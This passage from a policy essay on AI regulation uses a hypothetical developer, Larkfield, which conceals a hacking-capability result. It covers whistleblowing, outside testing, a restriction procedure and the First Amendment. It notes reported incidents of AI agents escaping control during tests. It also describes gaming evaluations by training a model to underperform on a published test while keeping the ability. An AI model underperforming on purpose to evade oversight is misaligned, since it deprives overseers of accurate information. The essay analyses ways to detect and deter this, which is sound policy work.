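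Larkfield may not silence her by contract or punish her for reporting. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

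These protections have limits. SB 53's special rules cover employees, so they may leave out a contractor who tests the model, and they don't cover leaks to journalists. EU whistleblower law protects some contractors and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use. A complaint to a federal authority could also bring on the state control that the founders feared. That risk makes hiding the result less attractive to them, but it gives the engineer a reason to hesitate if she thinks officials will overreact.

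Investigators can also ask for information that a company left out of its public reports. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during tests but admitted more than 80 to investigators. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said that the company had not given detailed information about dozens of incidents, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

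If these figures are comparable, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. That would be the most direct evidence so far that a leading AI developer's public account was incomplete. But the figures are allegations, and the missing incidents may have been trivial. The figures also concern accidents, not the results of capability tests. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

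The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum total would be $265,000. It could count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up related profits, which could cost much more.

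According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A better reporting duty would not have helped in the days before that, because a developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. Rules on monitoring would have to address undetected incidents.

### Outside testers

An outside tester would not need to repeat all of Larkfield's work. Suppose Larkfield reports that its model broke into four of forty programs. The tester picks three of the other thirty-six at random and allows two days each, with the debugging tool and ten attempts. The model can break into twenty-two of those thirty-six. The chance that it can break into none of the three is 14/36 × 13/35 × 12/34, or about 5 per cent. Testing three programs would therefore expose the understatement about 95 per cent of the time, assuming the model performs as it did for Larkfield.

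Outside testing works only if Larkfield gives the tester the right access. With one hour per program and no tool, the tester would probably confirm the company's report. Larkfield could also supply a weaker version of the model, leave its safeguards on, or schedule the test a few days before launch. A tester that depends on invitations has a reason not to complain, since the next invitation might go to somebody else.

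SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each model. It does not require outside testing, so a company can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and either evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. This is a stronger check, although the Commission has to decide which models justify the effort.

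A reliable system would let testers choose the model version, the tools and the programs. They would need time to improve their methods and permission to publish at least a summary without the developer's approval. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned the testers, so no company could replace a tester whose findings it disliked. Giving outsiders deeper access would also put the model's weights and Larkfield's methods at risk, so someone would have to protect them.

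Even a perfect test would show only that Larkfield's report was wrong. The founders might not have known, and a fine for concealment requires evidence that they did. To provide such evidence, companies could record each capability test in a register before starting it and keep the result for several years. SB 53 has a much narrower rule, which requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document. A full register would let an inspector ask what happened to the two-day test, but it could also discourage exploratory work unless engineers could record a test in a few minutes.

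### A published procedure for restricting a model

Even with better detection, officials could ask the founders for anything from a short delay to a complete shutdown. Congress could limit these demands by giving one agency the power to restrict dangerous models and specifying how it must use that power. The agency would publish tests and thresholds that apply to every developer. For hacking, the threshold might be breaking into twenty of forty unfamiliar programs, with two days per program and a standard set of tools.

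Before restricting Larkfield's model, the agency would have to run the published test and explain in writing why comparable models on sale did not need the same treatment. This would apply whether Larkfield, a competitor or an official first suspected the danger. The table gives one possible version of these requirements, with time limits that Congress could adjust.

| Measure | What officials must show in writing | When it ends |
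|---|---|---|
| Review before release | The model meets the threshold, or credible evidence suggests that it would | After 30 days |
| Release to approved customers only | The safeguards fail a published test | When the safeguards pass, or after 60 days unless officials renew it |
| Full withdrawal | A limited release would still risk severe harm | After 14 days unless a court extends it |
| Emergency order | Severe harm is likely before the normal steps could finish | After 7 days unless a court extends it |

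Officials would have to try the mildest measure that dealt with the danger. They would explain which safeguard had failed and what result would lift the restriction, so Larkfield's engineers would know what to fix. The company could ask an independent technical panel to repeat the test within five days and then appeal to a court. To extend the restriction, officials would have to present new evidence or show that the original problem remained.

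Under these limits, an emergency order issued on 12 June would have expired on 19 June unless a court had extended it. Officials could still have acted on the evening they thought the danger was urgent, but they would have had to defend the decision within a week.

### What the First Amendment requires

The procedure also needs to distinguish between restricting a model and restricting what Larkfield says about it. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing AI research is unconstitutional. They think a licensing requirement for releasing models is more likely to survive a challenge, either because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights or because courts would accept the requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which is a permit system with adequate safeguards.

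The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, and any restriction before a court ruled had to be brief. The censor also had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film. The federal panel that ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied similar reasoning to encryption licences. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court required less of a permit system for park events, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The Court still expected clear standards and access to a court.

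A threshold based on what a model can do resembles the park permit more than film censorship, so courts might accept less than the full *Freedman* safeguards. The proposed procedure includes most of them anyway, because without deadlines and an appeal, founders can't predict the consequences of a warning. The procedure should never let officials stop Larkfield from announcing that its model broke into twenty-six programs. Officials could more easily justify asking Larkfield to withhold the attack methods temporarily, but a compulsory order would face the stricter test for a ban on publication.

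Licensing, like secrecy for AI research, would need a new law, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of major economic and political importance. Mark and Scher also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. Congress could set the rights and deadlines in the statute and let the agency update the tests faster.

A harder disagreement is over what happens when the officials' time runs out. In the procedure above, Larkfield may release its model if officials have not made their case. Mark and Scher want a developer to demonstrate safety first, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. That default offers more protection against a danger nobody has yet measured. But it would also let officials block a model by doing nothing, and that kind of discretion makes developers nervous about approaching them. A reasonable compromise would require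 the developer to complete the published tests before the officials' time starts to run.

### Larkfield under the new rules

The next table combines the two approaches. At present, officials have a one-in-three chance of learning about the capability without Larkfield telling them, and the expected cost to Larkfield once they know is $300 million. Suppose that good outside testing raises their chance to 80 per cent, and that the testers' access to records raises the chance of proving concealment from 10 to 40 per cent. Suppose also that the published procedure always leads to a limited release, which costs Larkfield $100 million but removes the risk of a sudden shutdown. The benefit of a warning stays at $50 million.

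| Rules | Chance that officials learn anyway | Expected cost once they know | Loss added by the warning | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 1 in 3 | $300 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Outside testing only | 80% | $300 million | $60 million | $25 million |
| Published procedure only | 1 in 3 | $100 million | $67 million | $167 million |
| Both | 80% | $100 million | $20 million | None |

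The procedure makes state control certain once officials know about the capability, but Larkfield has less to fear because the restriction is much milder. With the procedure alone, the loss a warning adds would still exceed its benefit by more than existing fines could offset. If outside testing is added, the benefit exceeds that loss, and the company should report all twenty-six break-ins even without a penalty.

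The combination also gives the founders a reason to run the two-day test. If the danger exists, finding it and warning officials costs Larkfield $50 million, net of the benefit, while not testing costs an expected $80 million. If the odds that the danger exists are even, running the test saves an expected $15 million, minus the cost of the engineers' time. Under the present rules, with a fine large enough to stop concealment, the test would cost the company $75 million.

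A model that Larkfield uses only internally would remain a problem. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of learning about it without a warning, a restriction on its use would cost $100 million, and the warning brings no commercial benefit. Warning them then adds $95 million to Larkfield's expected losses. With a 10 per cent chance of proving concealment, the penalty would have to be $950 million to offset that. For internal models, whistleblowers and a right to inspect would matter much more than a promise of fair treatment.

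### Results just below the threshold

A threshold of twenty programs gives Larkfield a reason to report a result below twenty. Suppose its next model has an even chance of breaking into each program, independently of the others. One run of the test would give a result below twenty 44 per cent of the time. If the company ran the whole test three times, at least one result would fall below twenty 82 per cent of the time. Larkfield could then publish the lowest result without falsifying any data.

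When thousands of companies report results, researchers can sometimes detect this kind of manipulation because suspiciously many results fall just on the safe side of a limit. A handful of AI developers would produce too few results for this method. Officials would do better to require developers to report every run, or to have outsiders conduct the final test on programs the developer had not seen. Scores between fifteen and twenty-five could lead to more testing before officials decided anything, so a developer would gain less from lowering its score by a single point.

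Developers could also train a model to do badly on the published test while keeping the broader ability. Officials could make this harder by keeping the programs secret, while still publishing the scoring rules. They would need to replace the programs regularly and give developers enough information after each test to challenge mistakes.

Thresholds based on training compute have a different weakness, which is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need about 0.7 × 10^26 a year later and escape the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates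 to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but cannot change them itself.

### Broken promises, secret evidence and emergencies

The founders may doubt that officials would follow the procedure. The June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days before the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models offline. A statute would be harder to ignore, especially if restrictions expired automatically and developers could sue. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a company that wins after three months may already have lost its customers.

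With outside testing, the arrangement could work even if the founders had considerable distrust of officials. Suppose they think officials might ignore the procedure, in which case the expected cost returns to $300 million. In the combined case, Larkfield would still do best to give the warning unless the founders put the chance of officials ignoring the procedure above 75 per cent. Without outside testing, the warning would cost more than silence even if the founders trusted officials completely. A government with a poor reputation should therefore probably invest in independent testing first, since testing reduces the advantage of silence even if nobody believes the government's promises.

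Officials may have evidence that they cannot show Larkfield, such as an intercepted message about a plan to steal the model. A judge could read it in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it on the company's behalf. Larkfield would receive a summary with enough detail to answer the main allegation. The company would still be at a disadvantage, because the lawyer could not ask its engineers about the secret parts. The agency should not be able to rely on secret evidence to prove the capability itself, because a published test can measure it.

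The case for official discretion is stronger in emergencies. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it, so thousands of people could keep using copies after the developer withdrew it. A company can switch off a hosted model, although it cannot undo harm that users have already caused. Officials therefore need more freedom to stop Larkfield from publishing its weights than to interrupt a service on Larkfield's own servers. An emergency order against publishing weights could stay in place until the court ruled, with deadlines for both the agency and the judge.

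Barnett would object that a procedure built around release starts too late. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody might steal it, and other countries might never be able to verify that its developer had deleted every copy. He favours government powers to stop dangerous training runs before they finish. If he is right, officials would have to act on forecasts of what a model might do, and no published test could show whether Larkfield's next model would be dangerous. Such powers would need a separate justification, and developers would have a new reason to be vague about what they planned to train.
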